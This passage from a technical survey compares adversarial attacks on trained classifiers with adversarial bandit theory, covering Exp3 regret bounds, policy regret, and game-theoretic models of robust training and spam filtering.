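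Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, its detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined some of the others by hand, they found tricks that had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place used 320 and 608 queries and relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

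The third case is Facebook's spam detection. Its first layers block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries, and few events reach the final layer, where deep learning is most useful. The layers' combined verdict is not immediate, so a spammer learns little from each attempt. A laboratory attack on a single network does not include these obstacles.

The evidence is incomplete because the incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and a page that fooled the phishing detector completely would not be among its uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their presentation that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Attackers also don't need gradients to exploit the weaknesses that gradient attacks reveal. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the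 most effective ones, as Square Attack does with images. Expert attacks may also become cheaper, because coding agents can break some published defences on their own.

### What a norm-bounded score can establish

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but consider them useful because a precise definition lets researchers measure progress. They also expect a network that fails under tiny changes to fail under more realistic ones. If an attacker can make every change in a set S and others besides, robust accuracy against that attacker cannot be higher than robust accuracy on S. A low score on S therefore means the network is also vulnerable to the stronger attacker, but a high score does not measure robustness to the additional changes.

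This argument applies to an attacker who uploads image files and can alter them freely, but not strictly to one who uses a sticker and cannot change every pixel by 8/255. In the printing experiment, an attack that reduced accuracy to 1.0% on image files reduced it to 60.0% on photographs of the printouts. A low score on a norm-bounded test therefore shows that a network has a weakness, but a physical attacker may need a different way to exploit it.

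### Changes that training did not include

Some changes that people barely notice, such as shifting a picture by one pixel, are large in every norm. Gilmer and colleagues cite evidence that random changes such as small shifts and rotations expose errors, and that inverting an image's colours fools networks that have not trained on inverted images. They recommend reserving some kinds of change for testing only.

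In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested 48 adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against six unseen attacks. These were ℓ1 perturbations, warping, changes to JPEG compression data, artificial fog, artificial snow and a texture called Gabor noise. Each attack optimises its changes to fool the network. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

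For each attack, they added up a network's accuracy at six strengths and compared the total with a reference:

score = 100 · (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack)

If the two sums are 210 and 420, the score is 50. The reference prevents a weak attack from making a network look robust.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average score, six unseen attacks |
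|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. This is a harsh reading of their figures, since ℓ∞ training at 8/255 tripled the average score on unseen attacks. But this score was only about half the network's ℓ∞ score, and training with a larger ℓ∞ budget eventually lowered it. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 increased the ℓ∞ score by 5.5 points but lowered the ℓ2 score by 30.1 and the unseen score by 10.4, so choosing between these two networks by ℓ∞ score alone would mean choosing the one that does worse on every other measure in the table.

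Training on ℓ2 perturbations carried over better, both to ℓ∞ attacks and to the unseen ones. All the attacks were targeted, so untargeted versions would probably lower the accuracies. One ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist warping when the distortion was small, but tests with larger distortions showed that its robustness had not carried over.

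## Adversarial bandits compared with attacks on networks

Unlike the networks in the attacks described so far, a bandit learner is still learning when it faces the adversary.

### Rewards that follow no distribution

*Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a sender who repeatedly chooses one of several routes for data packets and learns only how well the chosen route performed. The performance of the routes is unlikely to follow a fixed distribution. The paper therefore makes no statistical assumptions and lets an adversary with unlimited computing power set the rewards.

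Let xᵢ(t), between 0 and 1, be the reward of arm i in round t, and let iₜ be the arm that the learner chooses from the K available. After T rounds,

regret = max over i of Σₜ xᵢ(t) − Σₜ x_{iₜ}(t)

An adversary gains nothing by setting every reward to zero, because the best arm then earns nothing either and regret is zero.

Comparing the learner with a single arm is a modest standard, but no learner could meet the much stricter one of matching the best arm in every round. Suppose a coin toss in each round decides which of two arms gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 0. Always choosing the right arm would yield a total reward of T over T rounds, but no learner's expected total can exceed T/2.

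### Why the learner needs randomness

Suppose a learner with two arms follows a deterministic rule. An adversary who knows the rule can predict every choice, and can give the chosen arm a reward of 0 and the other arm a reward of 1. After T rounds, the learner has earned nothing, but the two arms' rewards add up to T. At least one arm therefore has a total of T/2 or more, so regret is at least T/2. With K arms, the adversary can give every unchosen arm a reward of 1, which makes regret at least T(1 − 1/K), or 0.9T for ten arms.

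This works against any deterministic rule. If the learner draws its arm at random, the adversary can't know which arm will be drawn, even if it knows the probabilities. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* describes this randomization as surprising the adversary.

To keep its regret low, a learner has to randomise its choices and also shift its probabilities towards the arms that give higher rewards. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, a learner that tosses a fair coin in every round has an expected regret of T/2 over T rounds.

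### Exp3 step by step

Exp3 stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". The version in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) keeps a weight wᵢ, initially 1, for each arm and has one setting, γ, between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps.

1. Give each arm the probability pᵢ = (1 − γ) · wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_K) + γ/K.
2. Draw an arm with these probabilities and receive its reward x.
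3. Estimate the reward of every arm. The estimate x̂ᵢ is x/pᵢ for the arm drawn and 0 for all the others.
4. Multiply each weight wᵢ by exp(γx̂ᵢ/K).

The first part of the probability is larger for arms with larger weights. The second part, γ/K, keeps the learner trying every arm. Without it, the learner might stop trying an arm that gives low rewards at first and miss the high rewards it gives later.

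Dividing the reward by the probability corrects for how seldom the learner sees some arms. Suppose an arm has a probability of 0.1 and would pay 0.6. One time in ten the learner draws it and records an estimate of 6, and otherwise it records 0, so the estimate is 0.6 on average. In general,

E[x̂ᵢ] = pᵢ · (xᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) · 0 = xᵢ

Without the division, the average would be pᵢxᵢ. Of two equally good arms, the one the learner already favoured would then get more credit, and the learner would favour it even more.

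The estimates can be large, but every probability is at least γ/K, so no estimate exceeds K/γ. The exponent in the last step is therefore at most 1, and a single reward can multiply a weight by at most e (about 2.72).

With two arms and γ = 0.1, both probabilities start at 0.5. If the learner draws the first arm and receives 0.8, the estimated reward is 1.6 and the arm's weight rises to exp(0.08), or 1.083. Its probability in the next round is 0.518. One reward changes the probabilities little, but the weight updates multiply, so an arm whose estimated total reward is 100 ahead of the other's has a weight about 148 times as large.

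### How much regret Exp3 allows

Let G be the total reward of the best arm. Auer and colleagues proved in 2002 that, for any rewards whatsoever,

expected regret ≤ (e − 1)γG + (K ln K)/γ

The expectation is over the learner's own random draws. The proof tracks the sum of the weights, W, which starts at K. Write X̂ⱼ for the total of the estimates for arm j. At the end, W is at least as large as the weight of any one arm, so

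ln(W/K) ≥ (γ/K) · X̂ⱼ − ln K

But W grows fast only if the learner itself collects high rewards. If its total is G_L, then

ln(W/K) ≤ [ (γ/K) · G_L + (e − 2)(γ/K)² · Σᵢ X̂ᵢ ] / (1 − γ)

Combining the two inequalities gives a lower limit on G_L. The estimates are right on average, so taking averages replaces each estimated total with the true one. Choosing the best arm for j then gives the bound.

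A large γ makes the learner spend too many rounds on poor arms, and a small one makes it learn slowly. If the learner knows T in advance, it can balance the two costs with γ = √( K ln K / ((e − 1)T) ), or with γ = 1 if that value is larger. The bound becomes

expected regret ≤ 2.63 √(T K ln K)

The table works this out for ten arms. Its last column gives a limit that no algorithm can beat.

| Rounds | γ | Exp3's regret is at most | Per round | Worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least |
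|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 1,262 | 0.126 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | 12,620 | 0.0126 | 158 |

With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on total regret grows tenfold, so the bound per round falls by a factor of 10. The 1995 paper had proved a weaker bound that grows as T^(2/3), so its bound per round falls by a factor of only 4.6.

These bounds apply to the average over the learner's draws, and a single run can have higher regret. Because the reward estimates vary so much, Auer and colleagues warn that regret can reach the order of T^(3/4). A variant called Exp3.P adds a bonus to the estimates, with larger bonuses for arms that are less likely to be chosen. The bound in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* limits Exp3.P's regret to about 42,800 with 99% probability when there are ten arms and a million rounds.

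Another variant, Exp3.S, has bounded regret against sequences that change arms a limited number of times. Over the same million rounds, its expected regret against the best sequence with no more than four changes is at most about 75,700.

### What no algorithm can do

The limit in the last column comes from a theorem in the 2002 paper. For every learner, there are rewards that make its expected regret at least

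(1/20) · min{ √(KT), T }

The proof uses random rewards. Every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise, except for one secretly chosen arm, whose probability of giving 1 is ½ + ε. The learner can try each arm only about T/K times on average. If ε is comparable to √(K/T), that is too few tries to reliably tell the good arm from the others, and the learner loses about ε in each round it plays a wrong arm. These losses add up to the order of √(KT).

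The proof involves no opponent that reacts to the learner or tries to harm it, so the worst-case rate comes from how little the learner observes. In the stochastic version of the problem, regret can grow as slowly as log T because the reward distributions stay fixed as T increases. In this proof, the good arm's advantage shrinks as T grows.

Most of the gap between 16 and 1,262 comes from constants that were not optimized in the proofs. The two formulas otherwise differ only by a factor of √(ln K), which is about 1.5 for ten arms. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck later removed that factor with a different algorithm.

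### Adversaries that react

An oblivious adversary fixes all the rewards in advance, while a nonoblivious adversary chooses each round's rewards after seeing the learner's earlier choices. The distinction matters only when the learner chooses randomly, because an adversary that knows a deterministic learner's rule can calculate all its choices at the start.

The expected-regret bounds for Exp3 hold against both kinds of adversary, but they are harder to interpret against a nonoblivious one. Regret compares the learner's reward with what the best single arm would have earned on the rewards that actually occurred. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls this the best-observed arm. If the learner had played that arm throughout, a nonoblivious adversary would have responded with different rewards. In 1995, Auer and colleagues called the definition "a bit strange" for this case.

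*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) showed that a learner can exploit this flaw. Suppose every arm pays 1, except that whenever the learner plays arm 1, all arms pay 0 in the next round. A learner that always plays arm 1 earns 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Its regret is zero because the other arms paid the same as arm 1 in every round, but it would have earned T over T rounds if it had always played arm 2.

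### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret, which takes the adversary's reactions into account. Let xᵢ(t | h) be the reward of arm i in round t after the earlier choices h. Then

policy regret = max over i of Σₜ xᵢ(t | i, …, i) − E[ Σₜ x_{iₜ}(t | i₁, …, iₜ₋₁) ]

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing arm i from the beginning, with the adversary reacting to that. In the example above, policy regret is T − 1. Against an oblivious adversary, h makes no difference, so policy regret is the same as ordinary regret.

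No learner can keep policy regret low against every adversary. With K arms, at least one arm has a probability of 1/K or more of being played first. An adversary can choose such an arm and set all later rewards to 0 if the learner plays it first, and to 1 otherwise. Playing any other arm throughout would have received the maximum reward in every later round, so policy regret over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/K. Ordinary regret after the first round is zero because all arms give the same reward.

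An adversary can also target Exp3 by repeating its calculations and setting each arm's loss in a round equal to the probability that Exp3 gives that arm. The arms Exp3 favours then have the highest losses, so its probabilities move back towards being equal, and its total loss grows in proportion to T. Any single arm played in every round would have lost much less. This resembles an adaptive attack on a network, since the adversary must know exactly how the target works.

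The prospects are better if the adversary remembers only the last m choices. The learner can then divide the rounds into batches of length τ, play one arm throughout each batch and give the average result to an ordinary algorithm as if it were a single round. The adversary's memory of the previous arm affects only the first m rounds of a batch. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, and τ is larger than m, then

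policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the effect of old choices but leave fewer batches to learn from. For Exp3, the best batch length gives a bound of (m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), plus smaller terms. With ten arms, m = 1 and a million rounds, a batch lasts about 18 rounds and the main term is about 109,000, compared with a bound of 12,620 for ordinary regret.

A charge for changing arms is a simple case of an adversary with m = 1, because the cost depends only on the previous choice. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proved that the best possible regret then grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has now settled the exact rate for a cost of 1 per switch. Apart from constants, and as long as it is below T, it is

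K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K)

Playing one arm throughout each batch is therefore not quite optimal. Gan's algorithm switches arms at random moments within a batch and gives more weight to rewards observed just before and after a switch. All arms may become better or worse together over time, but observations close in time compare two arms under similar conditions.

Low policy regret does not guarantee low ordinary regret either. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which the reward for each choice depends on the learner's previous two. If those were the same, repeating the arm gives ½ and changing it gives 1. If they were different, every arm gives 0. A learner that always plays the same arm has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret over T rounds is about T/2 because, with its past choices held fixed, the other arm would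 have given 1 in each round.

In the game as described, a learner that plays arms 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on also earns ½ per round on average and has neither kind of regret, so the game doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that no learner can keep both low. The two measures can still rank learners very differently, so a claim of low regret against a reactive adversary needs to name the measure. For this reason, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses policy regret for opponents who respond to the learner's recent strategies.

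### Point by point

| | Adversarial bandits | Attacks on trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary controls | The reward of every arm, anywhere from 0 to 1 | The input, usually within a budget ε |
| Who moves when | The adversary sets the rewards before learning which arm the learner has drawn | The attacker chooses a perturbation after training has fixed the weights |
| Learning | Continues in every round | Has finished |
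| Standard of comparison | The best single arm on the same rewards | The correct label |
| Usual form of the claim | A theorem about all reward sequences | A test result that a stronger attack can lower |

A bandit adversary needs no budget like ε, because regret limits what it can achieve. If it lowers the rewards of all arms, it also lowers the standard the learner is compared with. In an attack on a classifier, the correct label stays the same whatever the attacker does, and without a budget the attacker could replace the picture.

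In an adversarial bandit, the adversary also sets the rewards the learner actually receives. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) points out that the learner still wants to maximise the rewards it observes, however they arose. A perturbed image, by contrast, misleads the network about what the image shows. Falsifying the rewards reported to the learner is a separate problem, and *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows how to attack the Exp3 algorithm this way.

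Randomness helps so much in bandit problems because the adversary must set the rewards before it sees which arm the learner draws. If it could see the arm first, it could again give that arm a reward of 0 and the other arm a reward of 1, and even a random learner would have a regret of at least T/2. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) makes the same point about attackers who see the chosen arm before they alter its reward.

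Most networks are deterministic, so a white-box attacker can calculate their output for any input in advance. A network that adds fresh random noise to each image is closer to the bandit setting, because the attacker must choose a perturbation before the noise is drawn. But the attacker can still search for a perturbation that works for most draws, as expectation over transformation does. In the bandit problem, rewards that are low for every arm the learner might draw are also low for the best arm, so they would not increase regret.

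The order of moves also matters when researchers apply bandit-style theory to adversarial training, in which the attack responds to the network's current weights. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) distinguishes adversaries that can anticipate the learner's choice from those that cannot. Some algorithms have low regret only against adversaries that cannot anticipate it, and the paper argues that this is why some regret guarantees claimed in earlier work on robust training did not hold.

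A trained network does not change, so an attacker who finds one adversarial example can keep using it. But a bandit learner can respond to repeated low rewards by moving to other arms. The attacker can also be the learner, as in the black-box attack that uses a bandit method to estimate gradients.

Exp3's theorem guarantees a limit on expected regret against any adversary that satisfies its assumptions, whereas a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could produce a lower figure. Certificates for networks are closer to regret bounds, but each covers a single image. A regret bound can fail in practice if its assumptions do. For example, if the adversary can predict the learner's random numbers, the learner is effectively deterministic.

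### Why neither measure implies the other

Exp3 is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best option available, even if that option is very bad. Suppose it chooses among ten classifiers for each of a million images and receives a reward of 1 for every correct answer. If an attacker has altered the images so that all ten classifiers get every one wrong, regret and accuracy are both zero. If the best classifier gets 5% right, it earns a total reward of 50,000, and Exp3 still meets its guarantee if its expected number of correct answers is only 37,380, or 3.7%.

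An algorithm with low regret per round can also still make errors that an attacker can use. A thief needs only one wrong answer to unlock a phone, and the bound for a million rounds allows 12,620 of them even if the best classifier is always right.

A network's robust accuracy on a benchmark is the same whatever inputs it later receives, so it does not show whether the network was the best choice for those inputs. Suppose the choice is between RobustBench's most robust CIFAR-10 network, with 93.6% clean accuracy, and Bunzel's best ordinary one, with 99.5%. If nobody attacks during a million rounds, and the images resemble the test set, always using the robust network has a regret of about 59,000. If instead every image is attacked, and the robust network gets 75% right while the ordinary one gets none, always using the robust network has no regret, and always using the ordinary one has a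 regret of 750,000.

Exp3 could choose between these two networks without knowing whether an attack was coming, and its expected regret would be at most about 3,100 in either case. But it would need feedback after each image on whether the answer was correct, which a classifier in ordinary use often doesn't get. It also wouldn't make either network more robust, so its expected accuracy under attack could at best approach the robust network's 75%.

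## Robust training as a game between classifier and attacker

The min-max objective of adversarial training describes a zero-sum game between defender and attacker, in which one side loses whatever the other gains. Spam researchers had treated classification as a game years earlier, without assuming the game was zero-sum.

### Filters and spammers

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave each player its own gains and losses. In its simplest scenario, the spammer gains 20 units when a message gets through and loses 1 for each word added to it, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile. The spammer adds the words most typical of legitimate mail until the message's total score falls below the filter's threshold.

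An improved filter takes this into account. When it receives a message x′, it considers every message that a spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x that the spammer would send as x′

A message that only just looks innocent may have many likely spam originals, and the filter then becomes more suspicious of it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 after the spammer added words. The improved filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one 164. These results assume that the improved filter is given the spammer's costs and that the spammer is still trying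 to beat the ordinary filter.

When both sides continued to adapt, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that spammers added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammers dropped them. The filter then stopped treating those words as signs of spam, and the spammers started using them again.

### Committing first

A mail provider has to install a filter before spammers can react to it. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds. The filter's weights w should

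minimise cost_filter(w, D), where D minimises cost_sender(w, D)

Here D is the altered mail that the senders produce in response to w.

The main alternative is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a filter designed for a Nash equilibrium is safe only if the equilibrium is unique, the spammer also plays it, and the spammer learns nothing about the filter beforehand. The last condition fails if the spammer sends test messages.

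They trained filters on 400 old emails at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections. In repeated significance tests, their best Stackelberg filter beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5 times. Against a zero-sum version, which assumes the sender wants to harm the filter as much as possible, it won 48 times and lost 9. Against a Nash filter, it won only 16 times and lost 14. Modeling the sender's interests realistically therefore helped much more than modeling the order of moves. But the senders of these emails had never seen any of the filters, so the test could not show the full value of planning for their reaction.

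### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose a defender has two classifiers and an attacker has two attacks, and each attack fools exactly one classifier.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | Wrong | Right |
| Classifier B | Right | Wrong |

With fixed choices, whoever moves second wins. If the defender always uses A, an attacker who knows this uses attack 1 and always succeeds. Attack 2 likewise always succeeds against B. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender picks the classifier that resists the chosen attack and never makes an error.

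Now let the defender use A with probability q and B otherwise, a mixed strategy. Attack 1 succeeds with probability q and attack 2 with probability 1 − q, so an attacker who knows q can achieve

max(q, 1 − q)

The defender's best choice is q = ½, which limits the error rate to 50%. An attacker who chooses between the attacks by tossing a fair coin achieves exactly 50%, whatever the defender does. So the order of moves no longer matters, and 50% is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many options has such a value.

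This protection disappears if the attacker knows which classifier was drawn. If the defender tosses the coin only once a day, the attacker has time to find out which classifier is in use, and then every attack for the rest of the day succeeds. Even if the defender makes a new draw for each submitted image, an attacker who can submit the same image five times will fool the system at least once with a probability of about 97%.

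### Randomised classifiers and equilibria

Real classifiers and attackers have infinitely many options, so von Neumann's theorem does not cover them. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices when the attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input changed or for the distance moved. The attacker does best by changing only inputs near the decision boundary and moving them to the boundary or just across it. This leaves a strip on the original side with almost no members of that side's class, so the defender should give that strip the other label. Doing so moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one.

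The result depends on the penalty. Pinot and colleagues describe a simple case without it, in which the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary and the defender cannot improve by moving the boundary, so the two are in equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) points out that standard adversarial training has no such penalty.

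Pinot and colleagues also proved that, in their game, a suitable random mixture of any fixed classifier and the best response to its strongest attack beats that classifier alone. On CIFAR-10, they used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained normally on adversarial examples made against the first, the other 20%. They reported 55% accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to the mixture, with a budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%.

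The 55% figure is almost certainly too high. Suppose an attacker ignores the second network and attacks only the first, which is then right on 42% of images. Even if the second network gets every image right, the mixture's expected accuracy is at most

0.8 · 0.42 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.536

The adapted attack did worse than a simpler one would have, assuming the first network was as robust as the one tested alone. So some of the apparent gain came from a weak attack, and a better one would presumably also fool the second network on many images.

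Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, dropped the penalty and let both sides randomise. They proved that

min over μ, max over Q of E[loss] = max over Q, min over μ of E[loss]

where μ is a mixture of classifiers and Q is a permitted way of altering the data, possibly at random. More strictly, the minimum may only be approached. The loss must be bounded and must meet a mild continuity condition in the input, which the error count of a standard two-class network satisfies. An attacker who has to choose before seeing the mixture can then do as much harm as one who knows its probabilities. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the existence of equilibria to a slightly different version of the game.

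Meunier and colleagues show the benefit of mixing classifiers with an example of three points on a line. Half the data lie at 0 with label −1, and a quarter each lie at −1 and +1 with label +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier assigns +1 only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½. Each misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered data and all of it under attack. Choosing between the two at random with equal probability reduces the expected error under attack to three-quarters, because the attacker must guess which way to move the points at 0.

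However, a classifier that always answers −1 is wrong on only half the data, whatever the attacker does. The example therefore shows that mixing classifiers can work better than using any one of them alone, but not that this problem requires randomness.

Knowing that an equilibrium exists does not reveal how to find it. For a mixture of L given classifiers, Meunier and colleagues have an algorithm whose best mixture after T rounds exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss by at most

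2δ + 2M√(L/T)

where M is the largest possible loss and δ is the error in finding the best attack. With four classifiers, M = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 0.04. The first term never shrinks, and finding the best attack exactly is usually NP-hard. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) avoids this difficulty by listing known attacks and defences in a finite table, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. The solution offers no guarantee against an attack missing from the table.

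When Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was just over one percentage point higher than with a single adversarially trained network. Training took four to twelve times as long. They used the better of two runs in each case and consider the experiments too computationally demanding to allow precise conclusions.

### Solving a game through repeated play

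Players can also approach an equilibrium by playing repeatedly and keeping their regret low. Suppose a zero-sum game has value v, the share of errors when both sides play optimally. Over T rounds, let the defender's regret be R_D and the attacker's R_A. Some single classifier makes errors on at most a share v of the attacks actually used, and the defender does almost as well as that classifier. The same reasoning applies to the attacker, so

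v − R_A/T ≤ average error ≤ v + R_D/T

If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the average error approaches v. The defender's average strategy, which picks at random from the classifiers it played, is then within (R_D + R_A)/T of optimal.

Auer and colleagues showed that a player who uses Exp3 can approach the guaranteed payoff without knowing the table of outcomes. In the two-by-two game, Exp3's regret bound is about 310 after 10,000 rounds and 3,100 after a million, so the expected error rate is at most 53.1% and 50.3% respectively, however the attacker plays. If the attacker always repeats the same attack, these bounds fall to 3.1% and 0.3%, while a defender who chooses by tossing a fair coin would still be wrong half the time.

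The guarantee applies to average play, not to the final round. Panayotis Mertikopoulos and colleagues, cited by Balcan and colleagues, showed that when both players use a common family of low-regret algorithms, their choices can keep cycling instead of converging.

### From games to robust learners

Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, studied an attacker who can replace each input with one of m altered versions. They proved that a learner can get close to the lowest achievable error by combining multiplicative weights, the kind of update that Exp3 uses, with an algorithm that only minimises errors on a given set of data.

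1. Give all m versions of each training input equal weight.
2. Find the classifier with the lowest weighted error.
3. Increase the weight of every version that this classifier gets wrong by a constant factor, rescale the weights for each input, and return to the second step.
4. After T rounds, classify each new input with one of the T classifiers, chosen at random.

The weights act as the attacker, which learns which alterations do the most harm. With a suitable factor, the standard regret bound gives

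worst-case training error ≤ v + √( ln m / (2T) )

where v is the lowest worst-case error that any mixture of the available classifiers can achieve on the training inputs. With 1,000 versions per input, about 1,400 rounds bring the error within 5 percentage points of v.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of m. In 2020, Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro obtained a similar logarithmic dependence for turning any ordinary learning algorithm into a robust one, and proved that this dependence is unavoidable.

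For deep networks, even the logarithm is large. A CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions at a budget of 8/255, so the same bound requires about 1.7 million rounds. The defender has to train a new network from scratch in each round and keep them all. No computer could store a weight for each version, so an attack has to search for harmful ones and may miss the worst. Gradient descent also isn't guaranteed to find the network with the lowest error, as the second step requires. The bound applies only to training images, and adversarially trained networks can do much worse on new ones, a problem called robust overfitting.

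Practical adversarial training updates the weights of a single network in small gradient steps. Regret bounds for these updates usually require the loss to be convex in the weights, which it is not for deep networks.

### When each side keeps giving its best response

Balcan and colleagues analysed what happens when the classifier and attacker take turns, each responding perfectly to the other's last move. They used a linear classifier with weights w and assumed that, given the label y, the features are independent and feature i has mean yμᵢ. As in the fast gradient sign method, the strongest attack shifts each feature by ε in the direction that lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. They call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then shift its mean to zero or past it.

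If μᵢ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and the feature's weight is positive, the attack moves the feature's mean for class +1 from 0.01 to −0.01. A classifier trained on the altered data then gives the feature a negative weight. In response, the attacker shifts the feature the other way, moving the mean from its original 0.01 to 0.03, and the next classifier's weight is positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough. The spam game of 2004 alternated for much the same reason.

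The game has an equilibrium in fixed choices, and the classifier is the same in all its equilibria. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, so the feature carries no average information about the label and the classifier gives it zero weight. In the example, the attacker uses only half its budget on that feature, because the full shift would make the feature informative again, with the opposite sign.

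Training can also reach this classifier if the loss includes the formula for the strongest attack, so that each weight update accounts for the attacker's reaction. Balcan and colleagues compared this method with alternating training on artificial data with many non-robust features and one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating training ended with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while including the formula in the loss gave 70% on both. They also trained a linear classifier to tell 0 from 1 on MNIST, with an attack budget of 64/255. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with the formula in the loss.

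These failures depend on how much the classifier changes before the attacker responds. The MNIST experiment used five gradient steps per round. With one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy, but with two, alternating training lost about 10 points. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues computes a new attack before every step, so this cycling is a weak explanation for its shortcomings. The analysis is more relevant to schemes that train for a long time on each set of adversarial examples they generate.

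### Giving the two sides different objectives

The defender tries to reduce classification errors and the attacker tries to increase them, but an error count has no useful gradient, so training uses cross-entropy for both. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is sound only for the defender. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error count, so lowering it also limits the errors. The attacker raises this bound, which does not guarantee more errors.

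Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the attacker can produce either of two outputs. In the first, the correct class gets a probability of 0.11, one wrong class gets 0.09 and the other eight get 0.10 each. In the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a single wrong class gets 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first output and 0.71 for the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first output, even though the classifier still picks the correct label there and would have picked the wrong one in the second.

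Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker maximise the gap between the logit of a wrong class and that of the correct one, as several earlier attacks do. Apart from ties, the classifier mislabels the image exactly when this gap is positive for some wrong class. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest gap. The defender then lowers the cross-entropy on that perturbed image. The players now optimise different quantities, so the game is no longer zero-sum in form, although their real interests are still opposed. Brückner and Scheffer abandoned the zero-sum model for spam filtering for a different reason, because the senders' interests are not the exact opposite of the filter's.

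Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against five attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy under any one attack, both at its best checkpoint and at the end of training. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong.

| Training | Clean accuracy, best point | Lowest accuracy under attack, best point | Lowest accuracy under attack, end |
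|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
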